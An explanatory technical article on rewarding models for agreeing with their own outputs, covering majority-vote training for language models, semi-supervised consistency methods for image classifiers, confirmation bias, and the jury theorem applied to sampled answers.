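# Rewarding a model for agreeing with its own earlier outputs

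## What it means to reward a model for agreeing with itself

Machine-learning models usually learn from examples paired with correct answers, such as a photograph labelled "cat" or a mathematics problem with its solution. Some training methods instead compare one output of a model with another output of the same model, then adjust the model to make matches more likely. Researchers were applying this idea to image classifiers a decade ago, and since 2025 they have applied it widely to language models, the programs behind chat assistants. It often raises accuracy, but it can also train a model to repeat a mistake more and more reliably, because matching outputs are rewarded whether or not they are correct.

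*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) illustrates its method with a question about a woman who sells eggs. Her ducks lay 16 a day, she eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest at $2 each. How much does she earn per day? Suppose a model answers eight times, writing out its reasoning each time. Five responses end on $18, two on $26 because they leave out the baking, and one on $14. A ground-truth reward compares each answer with the known solution of $18, so it gives 1 to the five and 0 to the other three. A majority-vote reward gives 1 to every response that matches the most frequent answer in the group. That answer is also $18 here, so the eight rewards are the same, but computing them doesn't require knowing the solution.

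If the counts are swapped, so that five responses end on $26 and two on $18, the ground-truth reward still goes to the $18 responses. The majority-vote reward now goes to the five responses that left out the baking, and the two correct ones get nothing. Only the stray $14 response gets the same score under both schemes. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) make the general point in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that the two rewards produce different training updates only on questions where the majority answer is wrong.

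### Basic vocabulary

When a language model answers the egg question, it computes a probability at each step for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Sampling means drawing the next token at random according to those probabilities, so the reasoning varies between runs, and sometimes the answer does too. The probability of an answer, such as $18 or $26, is the sum of the probabilities of all responses that end on it. These sums form the model's answer distribution for the question, and the most probable answer is called the modal answer.

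Eight samples only estimate this distribution, so the most common answer among them may not be the distribution's modal answer. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats this sampling error separately from the case where the modal answer is itself wrong. Drawing more samples shrinks the sampling error exponentially but doesn't correct a wrong modal answer.

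Entropy, −Σ p log p summed over the possible outcomes, measures how spread out a distribution is. For shares of 5/8, 2/8 and 1/8 it is about 1.3 bits, compared with 0 when all the probability is on one answer and 1.58 for an even three-way split. It is the same whether the answer with the 5/8 share is right or wrong. Many papers instead report token entropy, which is the same formula applied to the model's next-token probabilities at one point in the text. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, caution against reading low token entropy as a probability of being correct unless something else has calibrated it.

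A pseudo-label is an answer that the model produced and that training treats as correct. In the swapped example, $26 is the pseudo-label. A reward is the number a method assigns to a response. A policy update changes the model's parameters to make responses with high rewards more probable and the others less probable, where "policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for the model's probabilities over responses. One common update rule, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), scores each response by subtracting the mean reward of the group of responses to the same question and dividing by the group's standard deviation. With five rewards of 1 and three of 0, each rewarded response gets a score of +0.77 and each of the others gets −1.29. If all eight answers match, every score is zero, and the rewards for that question don't change the model in that step.

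The experiments repeatedly use two scores. Pass@k is the share of questions with at least one correct answer among k samples, and maj@k is the share whose most frequent answer among k samples is correct. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) gives exact versions of both, scoring a tied vote as the average result of breaking the tie at random. In the swapped egg example, one response drawn from the eight is correct 25% of the time, and a pair contains a correct answer 46% of the time. The full set of eight contains a correct answer, so the question passes at k = 8, but the most frequent answer is wrong. The gap between pass@k and maj@k is the share of questions like this one, where a correct answer appears among the samples but is not the most frequent.

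### The general objective

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, write the whole family of methods as one quantity for training to make small:

L = E[ d( f(x, t₁), f(x, t₂) ) ]

Here x is an input, such as the egg question, and t₁ and t₂ are two conditions under which the model processes it, such as two random draws, two wordings or two stages of a revision. The function f picks out the part of the model's behaviour that should stay the same, such as the final answer, the full list of output probabilities or the activity of internal units. The distance d is zero when the two results agree and grows as they diverge. E is the average over inputs and pairs of conditions.

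For the egg question, let t₁ and t₂ be two independent samples, let f extract the dollar amount, and let d be 0 for equal amounts and 1 for unequal ones. The expected distance is then the chance that two samples disagree, or 1 − Σ p², where p is each answer's share of the samples. With shares of 5/8, 2/8 and 1/8, this is 34/64, or about 0.53. Training can reduce it to zero equally well by moving all the probability onto $18, $26 or $14, because the formula doesn't include the correct answer. A model that replied "$18" to every question would also reach zero. Something else has to steer training toward the truth, either labelled examples mixed into the training or a starting model that already leans the right way.

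### The choices every method makes

Each method specifies which outputs to compare, which of them is the target, how to measure disagreement, and how to use the result to update the model's parameters. Laine and Aila (2016), in *Temporal Ensembling for Semi-Supervised Learning*, passed each image through a classifier twice with different random noise and compared the two predictions. In their temporal ensembling variant, a running average of the network's predictions from earlier in training replaced the second pass. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, compared a language model's sampled answers and trained it with reinforcement learning on unlabelled test questions. Africa and Mani tested seven methods, including self-refinement, in which the model revises its own draft, and bias-augmented consistency training, in which the wording of the prompt changes.

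| Method | Outputs compared | Target | Measure of disagreement | Route into the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two noisy passes | Predictions for one image under different noise | The other pass | Squared difference of class probabilities | Loss |
| Temporal ensembling | Current and earlier predictions | Running average of earlier predictions | Squared difference of class probabilities | Loss |
| TTRL | Sampled answers to one question | Most frequent answer | Match or no match | Reward |
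| Self-refinement | Draft and revision | The revision | No explicit distance | Fine-tuning on a pseudo-label |
| Bias-augmented consistency training | Responses with and without a misleading cue | Response without the cue | How improbable the target is when the cue is present | Loss |

The errors a comparison can expose depend on which outputs it compares. If every sample leaves out the same step, such as the baking, resampling will never reveal a disagreement, but rewording the question might. So some methods vary more than the random sampling. One procedure in Africa and Mani's study asks for a plain answer, an answer with written reasoning, and an answer in a structured data format. It keeps an example only if the plain answer matches at least one of the other two.

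The target determines which outputs training changes and what it moves them toward. Temporal ensembling trains a model's current outputs toward its earlier ones. *PaceReasoner* (2026) trains brief responses toward the majority answer among long ones, assuming that longer reasoning is more often right, but notes that a confidently wrong consensus can still reinforce errors. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) surveys other methods, which take the target from a slowly changing copy of the model or from answers to variants of the question. The target can also come from outside the model. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) compares training toward a model's own majority answer, the consensus of other models, and correct labels. A 7-billion-parameter model trained toward the other models' consensus gained 8.5 points on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, which was about 81% of the gain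 from correct labels.

Measures of agreement also differ in strictness. A squared difference over all class probabilities penalizes two passes that both predict "cat" if one assigns it 90% and the other 55%. Exact matching of final answers ignores confidence and reasoning, and it needs answers that a program can extract and compare. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, name this as a limit on voting methods, since many ordinary tasks have no rule for deciding whether two responses are equivalent. They also describe related methods that skip the comparison and reward a single response for the model's confidence in it.

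Agreement can change the model through a loss, a reward, or fine-tuning on pseudo-labels. A loss is a number that varies smoothly with the model's outputs, so calculus can be used to find how each parameter should change to reduce it. This works for lists of probabilities. Whether "$26" equals "$18" doesn't vary smoothly, so methods that compare sampled text usually turn the comparison into a reward and use it in a policy update. Fine-tuning on pseudo-labels is simpler. It keeps only the responses that match the target and trains the model to reproduce them as if people had written them.

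### Voting on an answer and training on the vote

Wang, Wei and colleagues developed a procedure that requires no training. It samples a set of reasoned responses, discards the reasoning and returns the most frequent final answer. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, it raised the accuracy of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model from 56.5% to 74.4% with 40 samples per question. They called the procedure self-consistency, a term that now also means the degree to which a model gives the same answer across passes, samples, rounds or wordings. The sampling must be repeated for every question, and *Batch-of-Thought* (2026) reports that it usually requires 10 to 40 samples. The paper also found that voting over only three samples roughly tripled the cost and lowered accuracy by 2.5 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

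Voting of this kind doesn't change the model. If the vote on the eggs is $26, one user gets a wrong answer, and the next user's eight samples come from the same distribution as before. Training on the vote changes that distribution. In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the change for one group in a simplified model where each answer has its own adjustable score. If the winning answer has a share f of the votes, its score changes by f(1 − f), and every other answer's score changes by −f times its own share. With five votes for $26, two for $18 and one for $14, the changes are +0.234, −0.156 and −0.078, each multiplied by a step size.

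Suppose the model's true probabilities equal the vote shares and the step size is 1, which is far larger than anyone would use. After one update, the probability of $26 rises from 62.5% to about 71%, and the probability of $18 falls from 25% to 19%. The next eight samples come from the new distribution, so $26 is more likely to win again, and the next update is likely to raise its probability further.

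A real network uses the same parameters for every question, so training on one question shifts the answers to others, and the majority vote can improve. Wilson and colleagues cite the TTRL results on MATH-500, where majority-vote training raised the accuracy of the vote over 64 responses (maj@64) from 66.4% to 85.2% for Alibaba's mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B. After training, a single response was on average more accurate than the original model's vote over 64, which voting alone could not have achieved because it doesn't change the responses.

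### Why developers want such a signal

He and colleagues give two reasons to train without human labels: human supervision is too expensive to keep scaling, and reliable answers become harder to obtain as models reach or pass expert level in specialised fields. Yang and colleagues order training signals from a person supplying the answer or judgment for each item to systems that generate their own tasks and feedback. Agreement rewards fall in the middle because people still supply the questions but no longer judge the answers. *DE-Venus* (2026) describes the majority answer as a stand-in for a missing verifier, but notes that samples from one model can share an error.

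*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), a project led from the AI company Anthropic, is the most direct test of the case where people judge badly. Its method searches for a set of labels for a whole dataset in which the model can predict each label from all the others. It penalises contradictions, such as marking two different answers to one problem as both true. Without that penalty, giving every item the same label would score well. One task was to pick which of two blog posts a man had written. Human annotators were right 60% of the time, while the model reached 80% after the search, the same as with correct labels. The researchers could check this result because correct labels existed, unlike in the situation developers worry about.

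In a more practical test, the researchers used the search to label 5,000 pairs of responses by which was more helpful, harmless and honest. They used those labels to train a reward model, a program that scores responses, and then used reinforcement learning against its scores to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of that year. When scored by a separate production reward model, the assistant matched, on average, a counterpart trained with human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding.

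The same researchers also built a task the method could not solve. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, and did not tell the model. Its labels could agree with one another about poetic quality, but that agreement gave no information about the sun rule, and accuracy was no better than guessing.

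## Consistency regularization in image classifiers

These methods were developed because labelled images are scarce. Photographs are easy to collect, but someone has to label them, and medical scans need a doctor to do it. Semi-supervised learning trains a classifier on a few labelled examples together with many unlabelled ones. Researchers usually test it by taking a fully labelled dataset and hiding most of the labels. They often use CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, such as cats, horses and airplanes, and SVHN, which has 73,257 training pictures of digits from house numbers.

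### Confident guesses and sparse regions

Unlabelled photographs can improve a classifier only if their distribution is related to the classes. In *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization* (2004), Grandvalet and Bengio built a method on the assumption that classes overlap very little. If each photograph is a point, with similar photographs close together, cats form one dense cloud and dogs form another, with few photographs between them. The cluster assumption is that the true boundary between classes runs through such sparse regions.

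A classifier's probabilities are nearly even close to its own boundary and more lopsided further away. Penalizing high entropy on the unlabelled photographs therefore pushes the boundary away from them and toward the gap. Entropy minimization adjusts the classifier to make this quantity as large as possible:

log-probability of the known labels − λ × entropy of the predictions on unlabelled examples

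The number λ sets how much the unlabelled examples count. On artificial data with two clusters, the method cut the average error from 14.9% to 14.1%, while the same kind of classifier reached 10.4% when it had every label. Grandvalet and Bengio then made the cluster assumption false by running the true boundary through the middle of each cluster. They chose λ by cross-validation, trying several values and scoring each one on labelled examples held out of training. The chosen values were close to zero, and the error was almost the same as without the unlabelled examples. Besides naming the classes, the labels made it possible to detect when confidence was a poor guide and the method should be switched off.

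*Pseudo-Label* (Lee, 2013) used a blunter version, training the network at every update on pseudo-labels, the most probable class for each unlabelled image. If a network gives a handwritten digit a 60% chance of being a 3 and a 40% chance of being an 8, this training raises the 60%. It therefore reduces entropy too, and Lee argued that it is in effect equivalent to entropy regularization. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, pseudo-labels lowered the error from 21.9% to 16.2% with 100 true labels and from 8.6% to 5.0% with 600. Lee started the weight of the pseudo-labels at zero and raised it slowly, warning that too high a weight disturbs learning even on the labelled images.

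### Comparing two passes

A pseudo-label from a single pass carries whatever error that pass happened to make. In 2016 Laine and Aila compared two passes instead, a method they called the Π-model. Each pass shifts or flips the image at random, adds noise, and switches off a random half of the units in some layers (a technique known as dropout). The two passes therefore produce different lists of class probabilities, z and z̃. The loss for a batch of images is the average of

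labelled loss + w(t) × ‖z − z̃‖² / C

where C is the number of classes and t counts epochs, or complete passes through the training data. The labelled loss is −log of the probability assigned to the correct class, and it counts only for images that have a label. The squared term counts for all of them. If one pass gives a photograph 90% for cat and 10% for dog, and the other gives 55% and 45%, the squared differences add up to 0.245. Dividing by ten classes leaves 0.0245.

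For temporal ensembling, Laine and Aila updated a stored prediction Z for every image after each epoch:

Z ← αZ + (1 − α)z

With the paper's setting of α = 0.6, the newest prediction makes up 40% of the update, and the weight of each older one is multiplied by 0.6 every epoch. Z starts at zero, which makes its early values too small, so the target is the corrected value z̃ = Z / (1 − αᵗ). Suppose the network gives "cat" 0.9 in the first epoch. Z is then 0.36, and dividing by 0.4 recovers 0.9. If the second epoch gives 0.5, Z becomes 0.416, and dividing by 0.64 gives a target of 0.65. The squared term then pulls the next prediction toward 0.65. An ensemble of slightly different networks usually predicts better than any one of them, and here the ensemble consists of earlier states of a single network. The method needs only one pass per image, which makes training about twice as fast.

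The weight w(t) follows the curve exp[−5(1 − T)²], where T rises from 0 to 1 over the first 80 of 300 epochs. Halfway through the ramp, the weight is 29% of its final value. Laine and Aila found that if the weight rose too fast, the network easily got stuck in a degenerate solution that did not classify the images meaningfully.

A network that outputs the same ten probabilities for every image has a squared term of exactly zero, like the model that replied "$18" to every question. At the start of training, the outputs are close to arbitrary, and the network can quickly reduce disagreement by making them depend less on the input. With 4,000 labels, a batch of 100 images contains about eight labelled ones, and only those eight add to the loss when cats and ships get the same output. If the squared term has a large weight this early, it outweighs the loss from those eight. Once the outputs barely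 depend on the input, any change that starts to separate the classes also makes the outputs more sensitive to noise, which the squared term penalizes. Increasing the weight slowly lets the network first learn from the labels to separate the classes.

With 4,000 labels on CIFAR-10, training on the labeled images alone gave an error rate of 34.9%. The Π-model reduced it to 12.4% and temporal ensembling to 12.2%, compared with 6.1% for ordinary training on all 50,000 labels. With 500 labels on SVHN, the error rates were 31.6% for the labeled images alone, 6.7% for the Π-model and 5.1% for temporal ensembling.

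Laine and Aila also tested the effect of wrong labels by giving random labels to a share of the SVHN training images and training on the whole set. Ordinary training lost accuracy even when the share was small. Temporal ensembling lost almost none with half the labels random, and it stayed above 90% accuracy with 80% random. In the 80% case, if the random labels were spread evenly over the ten digits, about 28% of the images still had the right label and about 8% had each of the wrong ones. Laine and Aila's explanation is that consistency groups similar images into clusters, and the surplus of correct labels in each cluster then ties it to the right digit.

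### Averaging the weights

Temporal ensembling updates each target only once per epoch, which is slow on a large dataset. Tarvainen and Valpola (2017), in *Mean teachers are better role models*, averaged the network's weights (its adjustable parameters) instead of its outputs. After every training step, a second network known as the teacher takes on

θ′ₜ = αθ′ₜ₋₁ + (1 − α)θₜ

where θ stands for the weights of the network in training, the student. The student's loss includes the squared difference between its predictions and the teacher's. Tarvainen and Valpola used α = 0.99 during the ramp-up, so that the teacher would quickly drop the student's poor early weights, and 0.999 afterwards, which averages over roughly the last thousand steps. With only 250 labels on SVHN, the error was 27.8% for labels alone, 9.7% for the Π-model and 4.4% for Mean Teacher.

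Tarvainen and Valpola also described a danger of consistency regularization that they called confirmation bias, after the human habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. The model generates its own targets, so the targets may be wrong. If they carry too much weight, the penalty for disagreeing with them exceeds the penalty for misclassifying labelled images, and the model stops learning anything new.

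A year later, Oliver, Odena and colleagues at Google Brain (2018) checked how much of the reported progress was real in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*. They rebuilt the main methods on the same network and ran 1,000 trials to find good settings for each method and for a baseline trained only on the labeled data. The methods still helped, but by much less than the original comparisons had suggested, largely because the baseline had improved. The table gives error rates on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels.

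| Study | Labels alone | Π-model | Temporal ensembling | Mean Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laine and Aila | 34.9% | 12.4% | 12.2% | not run |
| Tarvainen and Valpola | 20.7% | 13.2% | not run | 12.3% |
| Oliver and colleagues | 20.3% | 16.4% | not run | 15.9% |

Oliver and colleagues also tried a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. After fine-tuning on the 4,000 labelled images alone, its error was 12.1%, compared with 13.1% for the best semi-supervised method in their study, so pretraining helped more than rewarding agreement on unlabelled images.

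They also found that performance could drop sharply when the unlabelled images came from different classes from the labelled ones. Laine and Aila had seen the opposite on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, where adding 500,000 random web images cut the error from 26.3% to 23.6%. But they had kept all 50,000 labels in that experiment, so the unrelated images could hurt performance much less.

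### Measuring confirmation bias

Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, studied pseudo-labels without comparing the network's outputs between passes. They trained a 13-layer network on the labelled part of CIFAR-10 for ten epochs, then used its class probabilities as pseudo-labels for the remaining images, updating these labels after every epoch. Two extra penalties discouraged the network from putting every image in the same class and from making high-entropy predictions.

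With 4,000 labels, this basic version had an error of 11.4%, compared with 19.3% for training on the labels alone. With 500 labels, its error was 52.4%, compared with 43.6% for labels alone. The comparison is rough because the pseudo-label errors were measured on validation images and the labels-only errors on test images, and the training differed somewhat. Still, the procedure that helped a good starting classifier seems to have made a poor one worse. Arazo and colleagues also found that the network became much more certain about the images it got wrong during training.

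They tested two main remedies. The first was mixup, an existing technique that discourages extreme confidence by blending pairs of images and their labels in the same proportions. For example, an image made of 70% cat and 30% ship gets the label "70% cat, 30% ship". The second was to put at least 16 labelled images in every batch of 100. With only 500 labels, a batch would otherwise contain about one labelled image.

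| Version, CIFAR-10 with 500 labels | Validation error |
|---|---|
| Basic pseudo-labels | 52.4% |
| At least 16 labelled images per batch | 35.1% |
| Mixup | 32.1% |
| Both | 13.7% |

Adding dropout and random colour changes reduced the test error to 8.8%. With 4,000 labels, the two additions had a much smaller effect, reducing the error from 11.4% to 6.9%.

The penalties had to be balanced carefully. With 500 labels, a strong push toward confident predictions combined with a weak penalty against one-class solutions gave an error of 84%, close to the 90% of random guessing. A model can easily become confident when nothing forces its predictions to differ between images. The penalty against one-class solutions also relies on outside knowledge, because it assumes that the ten classes are equally common.

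The remedies also had limits. A different network design had an error of 29.5% with 500 labels until the researchers added dropout and colour changes, and its error with 250 labels remained at 24.8%. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) likewise reports that confirmation bias gets worse as labels become scarcer, and that the accuracy of the pseudo-labels early in training affects its severity.

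### FixMatch

*FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) combines pseudo-labels with consistency between altered copies of the same image. For each unlabelled photograph, the network first classifies a weakly altered copy, which may be flipped or shifted by up to an eighth of its width. If the network gives its top class a probability of at least 95%, that class becomes the pseudo-label. The network then trains to predict the pseudo-label from a strongly altered copy, which is heavily distorted and has a patch blanked out. If no class reaches 95%, the photograph adds nothing to the loss in that step.

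The threshold replaced the slow ramp. Early in training, few predictions reach 95%, so the labelled images dominate without any schedule, and pseudo-labels enter as the network becomes more confident. Lowering the threshold admitted more pseudo-labels but made the classifier less accurate, by more than 1.5 points at low thresholds. Sohn and colleagues concluded that the quality of pseudo-labels matters more than their number.

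The FixMatch paper compares its method with older ones on CIFAR-10 with 250 labels, using the same code and network for all of them. The error rate was 54.3% for the Π-model, 49.8% for plain pseudo-labels, 32.3% for Mean Teacher and 5.1% for FixMatch. With 40 labels, or four per class, the better version of FixMatch had an average error rate of 11.4%.

One control experiment removed the strong alterations, so the pseudo-label and the prediction both came from weakly altered copies. Accuracy peaked at 45%, then gradually fell to 12%, barely above guessing. The two copies were nearly identical, so the network was likely to make the same mistake on both, and training mostly reinforced what it already predicted. Strong alterations make it harder for the network to give matching predictions without using features that really belong to the class. Language models can collapse in a similar way during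 long training runs, with high agreement and falling accuracy.

Sohn and colleagues also trained with a single labelled photograph per class. With four randomly chosen sets of ten photographs, accuracy ranged from 49% to 85%, with a median of 64%. They then chose the labelled photographs by how typical they were of their class. With the same settings, ten highly typical photographs gave a median accuracy of 78%, while ten outliers gave 10%, which is chance level.

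A 95% threshold can't catch an error that the network makes with 99% confidence. In *SemiReward*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2023) tried to fix this by training a separate small network to score each pseudo-label from 0 to 1. In the first stage of training, this scorer learned only from the labelled images, which also trained the classifier, by predicting how close a proposed label was to the correct one. For the rest of training, it filtered the classifier's pseudo-labels. On image, text and audio datasets, the final models' pseudo-labels were 3.1 to 3.5 points more accurate than those of FlexMatch, a successor to FixMatch that selects by confidence.

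### When agreement between neighbours removes errors

It isn't obvious why training on flawed pseudo-labels should ever produce a classifier better than the one that made them. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, proved that it does under certain conditions. They call two images neighbours if altering them slightly can lead to the same picture. The conditions are as follows:

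- Separation: images from different classes are almost never neighbours.
- Expansion: if you take a small enough group of images from one class, the group's neighbours within that class, counting the group itself, are more than three times as numerous.
- Initial accuracy: fewer than a third of the pseudo-labels are wrong in every class.

Suppose ten photographs of horses have the pseudo-label "dog", and the expansion factor is five. The neighbourhood of those ten then contains at least fifty horses, of which at least forty are correctly labelled. A classifier that gives neighbours the same answer has to contradict either the forty correct labels or the ten wrong ones, and contradicting the ten gives a lower loss. Agreement therefore spreads the correct label to the ten photographs, because their correctly labelled neighbours outnumber them.

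The theorem bounds the error of the best classifier under an objective that rewards both fitting the pseudo-labels and giving neighbouring inputs the same label. That error is at most 2/(c − 1) times the error of the pseudo-labels, plus a term for the few neighbours that belong to different classes. Here c is the smaller of the expansion factor and 1 divided by the largest share of wrong pseudo-labels in any class. For example, if 20% of the pseudo-labels in each class are wrong, the expansion factor is 5, and no neighbours belong to different classes, then the classifier's error is at most 10%.

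The guarantee is for the best possible solution, which training may not find. Expansion also has to hold for all images that could occur, because the photographs in a training set are too far apart to be neighbours in this sense. To test whether that is realistic, Wei and colleagues searched the output of an image generator and displayed typical misclassified pictures with correctly classified neighbours. But the argument fails for a mislabelled group with no correctly labelled neighbours. If all white horses were pseudo-labelled as dogs, and no chain of small alterations linked them to brown horses, consistency regularization would preserve the error.

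Wei and colleagues also proved that training for agreement without any labels can sort images into the right groups, provided that each group is large enough, a condition that rules out the constant solution. This training can't attach the right names to the groups, because a classifier that calls every cat a dog and every dog a cat is as consistent as a correct one. A handful of labelled photographs is enough to tell the two classifiers apart.

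### What language-model methods kept

Researchers still use these ideas for images. *Revisiting semi-supervised learning in the era of foundation models* (2025) found that networks pretrained on millions of images can still improve by training on unlabelled data, using pseudo-labels combined from several such networks. *DualFete* (2025), on medical images, treats confirmation bias as a cycle in which a model grows more confident in its mistakes and harder to correct. In reinforcement learning for language models, *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025), which proposes a finer reward for TTRL, cites Arazo and colleagues.

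The pseudo-label is the idea that carried over most directly to language models. TTRL treats the majority answer as correct, just as Lee treated the most probable class as the true label. Random sampling has replaced dropout as the source of variation, and rewording a question corresponds to altering an image. Some language-model methods also take their targets from a slowly updated teacher, as Tarvainen and Valpola did. Others use something similar to FixMatch's threshold. Wang and colleagues, for example, make smaller updates on questions where the vote is sensitive to which responses were sampled.

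Two of the safeguards have no direct replacement. The penalty against one-class solutions relied on ten fixed classes of known size, but every mathematics problem has its own set of possible answers. More importantly, nearly all the image experiments included some true labels throughout training, so a model that drifted toward a wrong but consistent solution was penalized on those images. TTRL has no such term in its objective, so preventing that drift depends on the ability of the starting model. Wang and colleagues conclude that it is generally impossible to identify a modal answer as wrong without outside supervision.

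## When agreement is evidence that an answer is right

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out when the majority of a jury is more likely to be right than a single juror. His jury theorem assumes two possible answers, one of them correct, and jurors who vote independently, each with the same probability p of being right. If p is above one half, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% as the jury grows. If p is below one half, it falls toward zero, so a single juror is more accurate than any larger jury.

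For an odd number of jurors m, the majority is right with probability

Σ C(m, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ᵐ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than m/2

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k jurors out of m. With 15 jurors who are each right 60% of the time, this comes to about 79%, and with 101 jurors it is about 98%. If each juror is right only 40% of the time, a jury of 15 is right about 21% of the time.

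### More than two possible answers

A mathematics problem has many possible answers, so the correct one can win with far less than half of the votes. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 30% of the time and seven different wrong answers 10% of the time each. Any single response is probably wrong, but a large enough vote is almost certain to be right. If 40% of the responses are instead the same wrong answer, the vote goes to that answer, even though the model is still right 30% of the time. Voting works only if the correct answer is the most common one, which average accuracy alone doesn't determine.

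The number of samples needed depends on the gap g between the two leading answers. In m samples, the chance that the runner-up catches the leader is at most e^(−mg²/2). For a gap of 20 percentage points, 200 samples bring this bound below 2%. A gap of 5 points takes 3,200 samples, because a gap a quarter of the size requires sixteen times as many.

### Why a model's samples are not independent jurors

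Samples for one question are independent in a narrow sense, since no draw affects another. But they all come from the same answer distribution, in which the most likely answer is right for some questions and wrong for others. Suppose a model answers questions with two options, and each sample is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 30% of the time on the other half. A single response is right 60% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 samples gets nearly all of the first half right but only 5% of the second half, for a total of about 52.5%. Applying the jury theorem to the 60% average would wrongly predict 79%. With unlimited samples, the vote is right on exactly 50% of the questions, which is worse than a single response.

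Over the full set of questions, the samples' errors are correlated. Two independent jurors with 60% accuracy would both be wrong 16% of the time. Two samples from this model are both wrong 25% of the time, the average of 1% on the first half and 49% on the second. If one sample is wrong, the next has a 62.5% chance of being wrong, not 40%, because the first error makes it more likely that the question is hard.

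Adding more samples to a vote can also raise accuracy at first and then lower it. If the two accuracies are 85% and 40%, the model's overall accuracy rises from 62.5% with one sample to about 65% with three, then drops to 61% with fifteen. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study by Chen and colleagues that found the same rise and fall in majority-vote accuracy and attributed it to a mixture of easy and hard questions.

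Wang and colleagues give a formula that combines the two sources of error, sampling noise and a wrong modal answer. For a question with two possible answers, let B be 1 if the modal answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let V be the chance that a vote over m samples misses the modal answer. The chance that the vote is wrong is then

U = B + (1 − 2B)V

If the model is right with probability ρ on that question, V is at most e^(−2m(ρ − 1/2)²), while B does not depend on m. With 15 samples and 60% accuracy, B is 0 and V is 21%, so the vote is wrong 21% of the time. With 40% accuracy, V is still 21%, but B is 1 and the vote is wrong 79% of the time. Sampling noise helps in the second case, because without it the vote would always be wrong.

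The same holds for a whole set of questions. Let α be the share of questions whose modal answer is wrong, and suppose accuracy on every question is at least γ away from one half. The average error of a vote over m samples differs from α by at most e^(−2mγ²). In the example with accuracies of 90% and 30%, α is 50% and γ is 0.2, so a vote of 64 samples has an error rate within 0.6 points of 50%, and more samples would change it very little.

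### How often the majority is wrong

A false majority occurs when the most frequent sampled answer is wrong. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) found that the share of false majorities rises sharply with problem difficulty. They also report the accuracy of a 16-sample vote by Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba, on three sets of competition problems. The last column of the table is 100% minus that accuracy. AMC and AIME are American school competitions, and AIME is the harder of the two.

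| Benchmark | One response correct | Majority of 16 correct | False majorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 32.7% | 65.0% | 35.0% |
| AMC | 28.6% | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 7.7% | 19.2% | 80.8% |

Voting was more accurate than a single response on all three. It more than doubled accuracy on AIME. A gain that large from such a low starting accuracy is possible only because the correct answer can win with a small share of the votes. But the most common answer was wrong on four out of five AIME problems, and training on those votes would reward the wrong answers.

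How strongly a model's responses agree is only a limited guide to whether their most common answer is right. Ding (2026) tested this in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* with 265,000 responses from three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course sampled the responses, 50 at a time, to questions from AIME and from GPQA, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions. Ding measured agreement as the share of the 50 responses that gave the most common answer. The rank correlation between agreement and whether that answer was correct, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, was positive for every model and prompt but never above 0.59. The table shows the results on GPQA.

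| Model | Average agreement | Majority correct | Questions with at least 80% agreement | Wrong among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 76% | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 52% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 79% | 58% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 48% | 77% | 48% |

The largest model's answers agreed with each other the most, yet it was no more accurate than the mini version. When a strong majority of its answers matched, the majority answer was wrong almost half the time. Ding suspects that training after the initial stage can concentrate probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right, but did not test this explanation.

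A smaller check, with ten samples on each of 48 GPQA questions, found a similar pattern in Anthropic's Claude models. Opus 4.7, the largest, reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. For the mid-sized Sonnet 4.6, only 20% of the high-agreement answers were wrong.

Some of the agreement on GPQA reflected the order of the options more than the science. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1's majority answer stayed the same on only 56% of questions, and GPT-4.1 mini's on 35%. Both models picked option D too rarely, whatever answer was there. A few questions seem to have wrong or ambiguous answer keys, so the true error rates may be somewhat lower than the table shows.

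Zhang and colleagues used Ding's data to study why samples agree so much on wrong answers. They took groups of 50 samples whose majority answer was wrong, and used other groups on the same question to estimate how often the model gave each answer. Then they simulated independent votes with those probabilities. For the GPT-4.1 models, the simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the observed agreement on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME. A simulation that spread the wrong votes evenly over the wrong answers reproduced only 34% to 55%. Most of the agreement is therefore consistent with independent sampling from a model that gives one wrong answer more often than the others.

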